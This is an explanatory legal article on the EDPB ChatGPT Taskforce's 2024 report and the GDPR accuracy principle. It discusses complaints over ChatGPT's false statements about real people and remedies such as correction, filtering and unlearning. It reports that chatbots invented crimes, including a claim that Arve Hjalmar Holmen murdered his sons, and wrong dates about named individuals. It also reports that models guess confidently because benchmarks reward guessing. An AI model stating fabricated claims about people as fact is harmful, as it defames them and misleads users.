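# The EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce on the GDPR accuracy principle and ChatGPT's false statements about people

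## What did the taskforce say about ChatGPT's accuracy?

The ChatGPT Taskforce was a working group of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. In May 2024 the EDPB published the group's interim findings as *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. The report is about how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of information about people, applies to ChatGPT, the chatbot the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

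ChatGPT sometimes makes untrue statements about real people, and the GDPR requires information about people to be accurate. The taskforce took the preliminary view that this requirement applies to ChatGPT's answers, even though the system generates them by probability, and that OpenAI cannot meet it just by warning users that an answer may be wrong. The taskforce did not say which measures would be enough, and it had no power to bind or fine OpenAI.

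### Why the authorities set up a taskforce

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to suspend its processing of data about people in Italy. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes the order to breaches of the GDPR and Italian privacy law. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that one of the Garante's initial concerns was that ChatGPT, when it lacked a correct answer, made up realistic stories about people whose details came from the internet. Italy later lifted the ban, subject to conditions.

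Other countries were weighing similar steps. Spain's regulator asked the EDPB to look into ChatGPT, as Gizmodo reported, and then announced its own preliminary investigation on 13 April 2023, the same day the EDPB set up the taskforce. Reuters (2023), in *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force*, reported that Germany's data protection commissioner had said Germany could follow Italy's example.

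National authorities (the GDPR calls them supervisory authorities) investigate companies and issue fines, while the Board tries to make sure that they all apply the law in the same way. Most large technology companies fall under the one-stop-shop rule, which means that the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the cross-border cases against it. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so the rule did not apply and any authority could open its own case. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI set up an Irish company and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became its lead authority, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. Several national investigations from before that date were still open when the report came out.

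The authorities therefore risked giving different answers to the same legal questions about ChatGPT. At a meeting on 16 January 2024, the European Data Protection Board specified that the taskforce should exchange information on dealings with OpenAI and on enforcement, help authorities coordinate their public statements, and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. Its mandate did not cover other companies' products. According to Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*, the Board's members voted 18 to 12 against extending the mandate to other generative AI tools. A successor with a wider remit came later.

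### What the GDPR requires

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR applies to personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The law calls that person the data subject. Someone who has never used ChatGPT is still the data subject of an answer about them. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must comply with the principle. The investigating authorities treat OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT.

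The provision is a single sentence, and each part of it matters for ChatGPT:

- Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2025), a legal study of the principle, separates two ideas here, factual accuracy and temporal accuracy. A statement that someone runs a company may be false because they never did, or because they left last year.
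- The controller must take "every reasonable step" to deal with inaccurate data. This wording falls short of a guarantee that no error will ever occur.
- Whether data is inaccurate depends on "the purposes for which they are processed". *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* gives the example of sequenced genomes in biometric identification. A sequence with a few misread letters can still pick out the right person, so complete accuracy is unnecessary for that use.
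- The steps must ensure that inaccurate data is "erased or rectified without delay". A controller that knows of an error cannot simply leave it in place.

Article 5(2) adds that the controller must "be able to demonstrate compliance" with the accuracy principle, so the burden of proof lies with OpenAI. An authority that asks about accuracy is entitled to evidence that the company's measures work, not just a statement of what the company intends.

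The accuracy principle applies broadly. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Google Spain*, under the GDPR's predecessor, that all processing of personal data must comply with the principles on data quality. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* notes that member states may adjust how the accuracy principle applies in certain cases. However, Article 5 itself does not exempt machine-generated data.

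### How a fluent answer comes to be false

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how text continues. Diurni and Riccio, writing in *The Italian Law Journal*, describe such models as predicting the next word, or the rest of a sentence, based on what is most probable given the input. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, the software selects one, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

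This basic procedure does not look up facts in a record. If the training text contained a fact many times, the most likely continuation will usually be the true one. If it contained little about the subject, the model still produces a continuation in the form of an answer. Suppose a user asks for the date of birth of a little-known local politician. The model has learnt from thousands of biographies what a date of birth looks like and where it belongs in a sentence, so it can supply a date that has nothing to do with the politician, in a sentence that reads as well as a correct one would.

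An answer that reads as fact but is false and made up by the model is usually called a hallucination. Bad training data can make the problem worse, but it is only part of the cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how regulators have responded to hallucination, traces it to the design of the models, which are trained to produce plausible sequences of tokens rather than true statements. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada described the technology similarly in its 2026 findings on ChatGPT, writing that language models routinely generate content that sounds plausible but is "not necessarily factually accurate".

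### The accuracy passage, step by step

The taskforce begins by separating input data from output data. Input data is what goes into the system, such as text that OpenAI collects from the web or prompts that users type. Output data is what ChatGPT writes back. The distinction is useful because checking the inputs doesn't prove that the outputs are accurate. ChatGPT may give a wrong answer about a person even if every document about them in the training data is correct.

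The taskforce says that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT, and not necessarily to provide factually accurate information. William Fry's summary leaves out "not necessarily", but the qualification matters because Article 5(1)(d) measures accuracy against purpose. If training were the only purpose, OpenAI could argue that a false answer does not defeat it. OpenAI's own account gives some support to both sides of that argument. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI says that it uses training data "solely to develop the model’s capabilities", but also that learning about well-known people helps the model give more accurate responses.

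The taskforce focuses on what the technology does and how people use it, rather than taking the argument about purpose to its conclusion. It explains that, because of "the probabilistic nature of the system", OpenAI's current training approach produces a model that can give biased or invented answers (Varley, 2024, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*). It adds that users are nevertheless likely to take these answers as factually accurate, including information about individuals, "regardless of their actual accuracy" (quoted more fully in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*). The passage cites no study of users to support this prediction.

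The transparency principle in Article 5(1)(a) requires controllers to be clear about how they use personal data. The taskforce concludes that OpenAI must therefore explain that ChatGPT generates its output by probability and that the output has limited reliability. OpenAI must state explicitly that the text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up", a phrase that Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* also highlights. A vague line about possible mistakes would probably not meet this requirement.

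In the sentence that most news reports quoted, the taskforce writes that the measures taken for transparency are "beneficial to avoid misinterpretation" but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". This is because a warning changes how a reader treats a false statement but leaves the statement uncorrected, and the accuracy principle applies to the statement itself. A warning also reaches only the person using ChatGPT, who is often not the person the statement describes. activeMind.legal concludes in *Data protection recommendations of the ChatGPT task force when using LLM* that OpenAI must inform users and may still have to take further measures for accuracy.

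The taskforce also wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", which addresses the obvious defence that nobody can build a language model that never makes things up. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* suggests that this could have far-reaching consequences, since a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model. The taskforce was writing about the GDPR's requirements in general, outside the passage on accuracy, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads the report as also meaning that the difficulty of preventing false output does not release the controller from the duty of accuracy. How this fits with "every reasonable step" is less clear. One possible reading is that OpenAI can argue about which steps are reasonable, but not that the duty disappears because the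 technology makes it hard to fulfil.

### Legal weight

*EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the European Data Protection Board's announcement of the taskforce report, describes the report's contents as preliminary views that do not prejudge what each authority will decide in its own investigation. The report is not one of the formal instruments the GDPR gives the EDPB, which include guidelines, opinions, and binding decisions when national authorities disagree in a cross-border case.

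The report is some evidence of what regulators think, because its positions "reflect the common denominator" that the authorities had agreed on in interpreting the GDPR for their investigations. A company that relied on disclaimers alone after May 2024 could expect any of those authorities to object. An authority might also hold a stricter view, but the report would not include it if the others disagreed.

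An annex to the report contains a questionnaire that the authorities wrote together and several of them sent to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, its subjects include the legal basis for processing, transparency, security, retention periods and data subjects' rights. The report does not include OpenAI's answers, so readers cannot use it to check how well any particular safeguard worked.

### How the press reported it

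Many headlines presented the report as a verdict, including iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* and Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). The articles were more careful. Reuters wrote that OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output were "not enough to ensure full compliance" with EU rules, and iTnews Asia added that the investigations were continuing and full results were not yet possible.

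Even the careful version goes a little further than the taskforce did. The "not sufficient" sentence is about transparency measures, such as notices and disclaimers. The taskforce did not assess whether efforts to make the model produce fewer falsehoods were adequate. CPO Magazine confused transparency with accuracy in a subheading that said the EDPB had found that ChatGPT "falls short of transparency principle", when the taskforce's sentence describes a shortfall in accuracy.

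The headlines still had some basis, because the taskforce described a system that may make things up about people, users who are likely to believe it, and warnings that do not satisfy the law. A reader could easily infer that ChatGPT was in breach. But to find a breach, an authority would have to examine OpenAI's other measures, hear the company's defence and adopt a decision, and the taskforce did none of this.

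### What would be enough?

The taskforce says very little about how OpenAI should make ChatGPT's output accurate. It sets no acceptable error rate and does not say whether OpenAI should retrain the model, block certain answers or connect the system to reliable sources. For training data, by contrast, it lists examples of safeguards, including setting precise criteria for what to collect, excluding certain sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data that OpenAI has scraped from the web.

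The taskforce's remaining guidance is general. OpenAI must "implement appropriate measures" to put the data protection principles into effect, both when it designs the processing and while the processing takes place. Global Relay took this wording as a hint that the taskforce was not close to giving the advice national authorities were waiting for. On data subjects' rights, the taskforce observed that OpenAI steers people from rectification to erasure when correction is not feasible, but it did not say whether that satisfies the accuracy principle. In October 2026, more than two years later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described it as an open question whether a filter on ChatGPT's answers can satisfy the principle or whether the model itself has to change.

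## Can a system that predicts words be held to a duty of accuracy?

The taskforce treated false answers about people as covered by the accuracy principle, but gave little argument for this. Critics object on several grounds, and a complaint from Norway is useful for testing these objections.

In March 2025, the Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public role who has never faced a criminal charge. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in Trondheim in December 2020, had tried to murder the third, and was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years. None of this happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between them is close to the one in the story.

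According to noyb, OpenAI broke Article 5(1)(d) because it did not take every reasonable step to make the output accurate. OpenAI warns users that output "may not always be accurate", but noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot comply.

### Is an invented sentence personal data?

OpenAI could reply that the murder story is not information about Holmen, because it is not based on any fact about him. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the lawyers Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) argue that whether such a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

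Most readers would take the Holmen answer as a statement of fact, because it gives a date, a place and a prison sentence in the style of a news summary. If a user had asked for a crime novel with a villain of the same name, the same events would look like fiction. Some cases will be harder, because a text that one person requested as fiction can look like fact to someone else.

EU case law supports a broad definition of personal data. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that "any information" includes opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. The information only has to relate to the person through its "content, purpose or effect". ChatGPT's answer is about Holmen, and it could affect him badly if it reached people in his home town, as he fears.

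*Nowak* does not settle the matter, because the CJEU was not dealing with invented facts. However, the Court was concerned that a narrow definition of personal data would leave information outside every safeguard in the law, including the rules on data quality. This concern applies strongly to false statements, because the accuracy principle would have almost nothing to apply to if untrue statements did not count as personal data.

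A better objection is that some output isn't about anyone in particular. Barczentewicz, in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, gives the example of a model that assumes "John Smith" is a man and guesses his birth year from his job title. Many people have that name, and the guess may not identify any of them. But in Holmen's case, the full name, the home town and the three sons together identify one man.

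### Accurate for what purpose?

*Nowak* also shows how the purpose test works. Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant who had failed an exam four times and wanted to see his script. The CJEU held that his answers were his personal data, but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct them afterwards. The script was meant to show what he knew on the day, and his mistakes were part of that. It would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up the papers and attributed another candidate's answers to him.

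The Court applied the same test in *Deldits*, which concerned an Iranian refugee whom the Hungarian authorities had registered as female, although the refugee's medical certificates recorded a male gender identity. According to the CJEU's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Hungarian court had to consider why the authorities had collected the gender data. If the purpose was to identify the person, the data would appear to refer to the gender the person lived in, and "female" would be wrong.

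OpenAI could use *Nowak*, together with the taskforce's statement that the purpose of the processing is training, to argue that a false answer shows what the model has learnt, just as a wrong exam answer shows what the candidate knows. This argument works when an engineer is testing the model, but much less well when a member of the public asks who Arve Hjalmar Holmen is, because the purpose then is to answer the question. A closer comparison is the example in *Nowak* of mixed-up exam scripts, where one candidate's answers end up under another's name.

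Training and answering are therefore best treated as separate operations with separate purposes. Both judgments refer to the purpose for which data was collected, and nobody collected the murder story. But the GDPR itself refers to the purposes for which data "are processed", which can include generating an answer.

A remaining difficulty is that people use ChatGPT for many things. Barczentewicz describes two ways of thinking about language models, as creative tools and as tools for organising information. If they are creative tools, the accuracy requirement arguably does not apply directly to their output, because nobody should read it as true or false. But he accepts that tighter limits on training data and more prominent warnings might then be justified for a tool valued mainly for its creativity.

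He prefers to see language models as information tools, partly because people already use them like search engines. That makes it harder to deny that accuracy matters, so his case depends on how much effort the law can demand. It would be sensible to decide how much accuracy matters based on what the user requests. Someone who asks whether a politician has a criminal record needs an accurate answer, but someone who asks for a comic poem about the politician doesn't.

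### Do warnings help?

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes the view that whether a system's outputs need to be accurate depends on what the system is used for. The ICO enforces the UK's own version of the GDPR, and the EDPB's views do not bind it. It published its position in draft in April 2024, a month before the taskforce reported. In *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, the law professor Christakis (2024) quotes the draft's central point, that the specific purpose of a model "is what determines whether the outputs need to be accurate".

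The ICO said, for example, that a model that helps game designers with storylines doesn't have to be factually accurate and can attach invented details to real people. But a model that summarises customer complaints must get the customers' information right. The ICO also wanted developers to set out "clear expectations for users" about how accurate the output is.

The ICO has kept to this position. It published its final response on 12 December 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*. In the chapter on accuracy, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, the ICO wrote that its view "remains largely the same". According to Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response*, organisations should rely on this response and the existing AI guidance until the ICO updates that guidance.

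The ICO (2026) also plans to develop an AI code of practice in 2026/27, and Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the code in August as still in preparation.

The ICO's approach is closer to the taskforce's than it first appears. Under the ICO's approach, clear information helps to stop people from using a model for tasks it is not accurate enough to do. It does not excuse errors in tasks that need accuracy, so a company could not keep producing false summaries of complaints just by adding a warning. If answering questions about real people is one of ChatGPT's purposes, the ICO's approach, like the taskforce's, requires more than a notice. The ICO's approach would help OpenAI mainly if the company could show that ChatGPT has no such purpose.

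It is also unclear whether people pay attention to warnings. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) cites research in which many users accepted text as accurate because it was fluent and had no obvious inconsistencies. Christakis, who calls the warnings "explainers" rather than disclaimers, also accepts that people tend to overestimate technology's abilities.

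Another weakness of a standing notice is that it appears beside true and false answers alike, so readers can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. Anyone who copies an answer can also leave the notice out. A message that ChatGPT has no reliable information about the person would be far more useful. Whether OpenAI can be expected to provide one depends on why models guess.

### What is a reasonable step?

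*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from OpenAI, offers a mathematical explanation. It starts with the base model, the model after it has learnt to predict text but before developers refine its behaviour. A base model learns spelling easily because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model cannot work out a person's birthday if it was not in the training data.

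Their rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their share is a good estimate of how much is missing from the data altogether. The precise version of the rule, for a date with 364 wrong answers, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that are the only mention of a particular fact. δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the data, and it is usually small in a base model. Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The formula gives 20% minus about 0.5% minus about 1.5%, so the model would be wrong at least 18% of the time, minus δ. The proof assumes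 that everything in the training data is true.

This is bad news for people like Holmen, since there is usually little text about private individuals. However, Kalai and colleagues stress that a finished product can say "I don't know" instead of making something up. It often doesn't, which they blame on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

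Suppose a model is asked for 3,650 birthdays it has no information about. If it guesses every time, it will get about 10 right and make about 3,640 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it will make no false statements but score zero, so the guessing model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering and setting the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A blind guess at a birthday would then lose almost nine points on average, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know".

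OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answer | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, and its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are weak evidence of ChatGPT's error rate in late 2026. But they show that OpenAI could already cut errors substantially by letting a model decline to answer.

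The research therefore supports arguments on both sides. OpenAI can point to a proof that training on accurate text does not prevent errors. A regulator can reply that the model could decline to answer, and that very little is lost when it does so on a question about a private person for which it has no good information. Connecting ChatGPT to web search may also help. In the complaint, noyb acknowledged that a newer model with search might be less likely to repeat the story about Holmen.

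Nobody seems to have good figures on how often chatbots make false statements about people. Magnussen and Böhme searched noyb's complaints and three databases of AI incidents, and found very few documented cases. Several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models did not mention the accuracy of personal data. The errors may be rare, as Christakis believes, or the people concerned may seldom find out about them. Without a measured rate, an authority will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are working.

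### Would a strict reading outlaw language models?

Barczentewicz attributes the following argument to some privacy activists, and rejects it:

1. Users can prompt language models to produce inaccurate output about identifiable people.
2. At least some of this output breaches the accuracy principle.
3. Providers can only offer language models lawfully in the EU if they make such output technically impossible.
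4. They cannot currently do so.
5. Language models are therefore illegal under the GDPR.

Barczentewicz accepts that an inaccurate answer could breach the GDPR, but only if the provider has failed to take proportionate measures within its powers. He therefore rejects the third step of the argument, and he is right that it does not follow from the second. If only some false answers are breaches, a provider can comply without preventing all of them.

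Christakis objects to the same step. In his study, which the technology industry group CCIA Europe funded, he argues against demanding absolute accuracy or fining a company for every error, such as a wrong guess at a celebrity's birthday. He reads the words "every reasonable step" as suggesting that the law may not require measures that are excessively expensive or technically unfeasible. He also argues that regulators should not apply the principle to language models as they would to a database, because the models do not look up records.

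This still leaves OpenAI with much to do, as his own list of available measures shows. One measure is software that detects when a question probably names a private person and then declines to answer, which might well have stopped the answer about Holmen.

noyb does not need the third step to win Holmen's case. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it is accurate about one man, and it suggests a fine. Its claim that OpenAI's warning amounts to an admission goes further, because it implies that a system that sometimes makes mistakes can never comply. The words "every reasonable step" do not support that. The taskforce did not adopt the third step either. It refused to accept technical impossibility as an excuse, which stops a provider from using the fourth step as a defence but does not turn every error into a breach.

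Kalai and colleagues also cast some doubt on the fourth step. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would not hallucinate. But it would be much less useful than ChatGPT, so in practice the dispute is about how much usefulness the law can require a provider to give up.

Barczentewicz thinks the accuracy principle should require little of language models, and compares them to search engines, which the CJEU treated flexibly because of their value to the public. The comparison is limited because a search engine leads to a page that someone else wrote and can correct, whereas the story about Holmen had no source outside ChatGPT.

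### The EDPB's 2026 draft

The Board has since addressed output directly in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it opened to public consultation in July 2026. The guidelines concern the collection of training data from the internet. Under the draft, developers should consider "the final result of the AI training" to minimise the risk of incorrect output. If they expect a model on the market to produce personal data, it "should be compliant with the principle of accuracy".

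This makes it hard to argue that accuracy stops mattering after training. The reference to minimising risk also fits the view that the law requires serious effort rather than perfection, although the draft does not specify how much risk may remain.

The EDPB's practical recommendations on accuracy all concern input data. It advises developers to use reliable sources where possible, record when they collected the data, and check samples for errors before training. These steps will not prevent a model from combining true information into a false statement. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a child abuser and a con man who preyed on widows. Magnussen and Böhme explain that the crimes came from court cases he had reported on.

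## Can a false statement about a person be corrected or erased?

On 29 April 2024, a few weeks before the taskforce reported, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a man. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes him only as a public figure, but according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024), noyb's founder Max Schrems confirmed that he was the complainant. The error is trivial next to the murder story about Holmen, but it makes a good test case because the correct answer is a single fact that Schrems can easily prove.

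Schrems asked OpenAI to rectify or erase the date, and OpenAI refused. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. According to noyb's account, which Christakis quotes, OpenAI then said that a complete block would violate its "freedom to inform" and the public's right to be informed, because Schrems is a public figure.

The GDPR partly supports this objection. The right to erasure in Article 17 applies only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, and does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A politician could not use it to remove every mention of their career from ChatGPT. But Schrems only wanted OpenAI to deal with one date, and the public has no obvious interest in a wrong one. The right to rectification in Article 16 has no exception for corrections that are technically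 difficult. The conflict with the public's right to know arose because OpenAI's only tool could not target that date alone.

### How removal became the substitute for correction

OpenAI had given a similar answer a year earlier to Łukasz Olejnik, a privacy and security researcher. ChatGPT had written a biography of him that gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with articles he had not written. He asked for a correction on 27 March 2023. In *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, his lawyer Gawronski (2023) told the Polish authority that OpenAI first treated the request as settled because it had blocked answers to questions containing Olejnik's name. On 18 April, OpenAI wrote that it was "unable to change the information" and offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name.

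Between the request and that reply, Italy's Garante had set its conditions for lifting the ban on ChatGPT. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of them. One condition, also described in the Garante's public summary, required OpenAI to provide tools for people to request the correction of inaccurate output about them, whether or not they used ChatGPT. If correction was not technically possible, people had to be able to have the data erased.

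OpenAI's privacy policy has a similar fallback. In the version that Christakis quoted in December 2024, OpenAI invites people to report inaccurate output about themselves but warns that it "may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance". They can then ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's output. The version that Gawronski quoted in August 2023 was almost the same. The taskforce noted this practice in May 2024 without approving or rejecting it. Global Relay took the taskforce's remark to imply that people cannot get false information corrected but can stop ChatGPT from generating it again.

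The Italian order weakly supports this practice. The Garante was setting terms for ending an emergency measure and reserved the right to intervene again. It also required erasure of the data, whereas OpenAI offers to remove the data from the output, which may leave it in the model.

### Where is the personal data?

If the trained model contains personal data about Schrems, he can ask OpenAI to correct or delete it there. If the model contains none, his rights apply only to the rest of the system, including the prompts and answers.

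In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), the data protection authority (DPA) in Hamburg argued that such models contain no personal data. The software splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments called tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which reveals anything about her. During training, the model learns how tokens relate to each other, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. The DPA regards this as a pattern in the German language, not information about a person. It contrasts tokens with the data in the CJEU's cases, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them.

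Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce personal information from their training data. The Hamburg authority doubts that this changes the legal position, because means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort don't count under the law. In one project, 25 million queries cost only about $200, but the authority replies that this figure leaves out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

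It concludes that someone who gets false information about themselves from a company's chatbot can demand that the company correct the output and, where the law provides for it, erase it. They can't demand the same for the model, and the accuracy principle does not apply to the model either.

The argument from tokens is not very convincing, because a page of letters can contain information about a person even though single letters do not. Critics have a simpler reply, which Christakis sums up as "If it comes out, it must be in there". This reply works best for facts that appear all over the internet, such as Donald Trump's date of birth. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the critics with research showing that most language models memorise parts of their training data word for word or nearly so. Germany's federal data protection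 authority, the BfDI (2025), also accepts that models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the law professor Pesch (2025) disputes the point about effort, writing that chatbot users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is …".

Schrems's case is harder for the critics because the date ChatGPT gave was false. ChatGPT may have picked up a wrong date from a website, or it may have guessed. If it guessed, it had only a general tendency to produce a plausible date, with no stored date to correct.

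The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which it adopted in December 2024, leaves room for this possibility. The EDPB explains that a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data from training, and that people may be able to extract data that is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. It therefore rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Authorities must decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

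- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, using any means reasonably likely to be used
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

An authority needs evidence that a model's output does not relate to the people whose data trained it before accepting a claim that the model is anonymous. A model that answers questions about Schrems would probably fail this test, even if its answers were wrong. But the EDPB did not apply the test to ChatGPT or explain how to rectify a model that fails.

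The Hamburg authority may since have abandoned its view. Pesch reports, based on two independent sources, that it did so expressly at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training.

On either view, an effective remedy for Schrems has to change ChatGPT's future answers. Even if his rights cover only output, correcting one saved conversation would not help him if ChatGPT gave the wrong date again the next day. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI can change those answers without changing the model.

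### Four ways to fix a date of birth

OpenAI could delete the texts about Schrems from its training data and train a new model from scratch. This comes closest to full erasure, but it would not rectify the error, because the new model would not have learnt the correct date.

OpenAI would first have to find the texts about a person in its training data. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) sets out OpenAI's position in a complaint from the Netherlands about access to personal data. OpenAI told the complainant that its training data is unstructured and has no index of people. It said it can search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this will not find everything about a person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

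OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The promise did not cover models it had already trained. The DPC closed the case because the complainant did not reply when it asked whether they were satisfied, so the closure is not a ruling that these measures are enough.

A name and a date of birth are harder to search for than an email address, because other people share them and many texts about Schrems will contain neither in full. Deleting the texts might also make the problem worse, because Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays suggests that a model trained on less text about Schrems is more likely to guess. Christakis adds that constant retraining would be expensive and bad for the environment.

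**Unlearning or editing.** OpenAI could instead change the existing model. In unlearning, developers typically train the model a little further so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted information, while trying to preserve everything else. In editing, they adjust parameters so that the model connects the name with a different fact. Successful unlearning would resemble erasure. Of the four remedies, only an edit that replaced the wrong date with the right one would rectify the model itself.

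Both techniques can fail when a user rephrases the question. A model that no longer gives the wrong date when asked "When was Max Schrems born?" may still give it in another language or use it to work out his age. Unlearning also has trouble with guesses, because it needs something specific to remove. If the model produces a different date each time, suppressing one leaves the others.

The changes can also damage other knowledge. The Hamburg authority writes that developers cannot adjust specific parameters without putting the whole model at risk. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the part of a model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot then kept bringing up the bridge, whatever the question. But Anthropic intended a strong effect, so the experiment is weak evidence about the side effects of a small correction.

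Pesch thinks unlearning is usually laborious, not impossible as providers claim. She worries more that removing one person's data may make it easier to extract the data that remains, citing 2024 work by Hayes and colleagues. She also thinks there is not enough evidence that privacy measures for language models are effective, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can assume that unlearning would work for Schrems.

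**Filtering by name.** An output filter is much quicker to set up. It looks for a name in the question or answer and blocks the response if it finds a match. Christakis notes that the filter can also check whether the person has asked for removal.

Gawronski argues that blocking Olejnik's name restricted processing rather than rectifying or erasing the data, because OpenAI kept the data and only stopped showing it to users. Restriction is a separate right under Article 18, which Olejnik had not invoked. The argument is strong if the model contains personal data. If the Hamburg paper is right that it does not, there is nothing in the model to erase, although the training data remains. Either way, a filter does not give users the correct date.

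A filter that relies on names can stop ChatGPT from discussing anyone who shares the name, and it can miss a misspelling or a description such as "the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb". The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* concludes that OpenAI's removal form can limit the damage but will not solve the problem.

For a private person like Holmen, a complete block may still be a good result, since the public loses very little. For Schrems, the filter would have to remove the date and leave the rest of the answer. Christakis wrote in December 2024 that filters might be able to do this in future. If they can, OpenAI would lose most of its argument about the public's right to know.

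ChatGPT can also search the web for the correct fact before it answers. The system finds a page about Schrems and adds its text to the prompt, and the model takes his date of birth from that text. OpenAI could get a similar result by keeping a list of verified corrections and adding the relevant one to the prompt whenever a question concerns a person on the list. This comes closest to rectifying the output because the user would see the right date, which is what Schrems wanted, although the model itself would stay the same.

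This remedy fails if the system doesn't search, finds a page about someone else with the same name, or relies on an inaccurate page. It also does little for people with no reliable page about them, who are the people a model is most likely to guess about. A list of corrections would avoid some of these problems, but OpenAI would have to verify each request and store more personal data.

### Can the rules for search engines help?

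The CJEU addressed a similar problem with search engines in *Google Spain* (2014). It held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the page stays online. The search engine has to weigh the request against the public's interest in the information, which is stronger when the person is in public life.

Christakis would apply this approach to chatbots. A provider could refuse to remove all output about a public figure, but it would still have to make every reasonable effort to remove inaccurate information about them. The CJEU limited a search engine's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and Christakis thinks the same limit should apply to chatbot providers.

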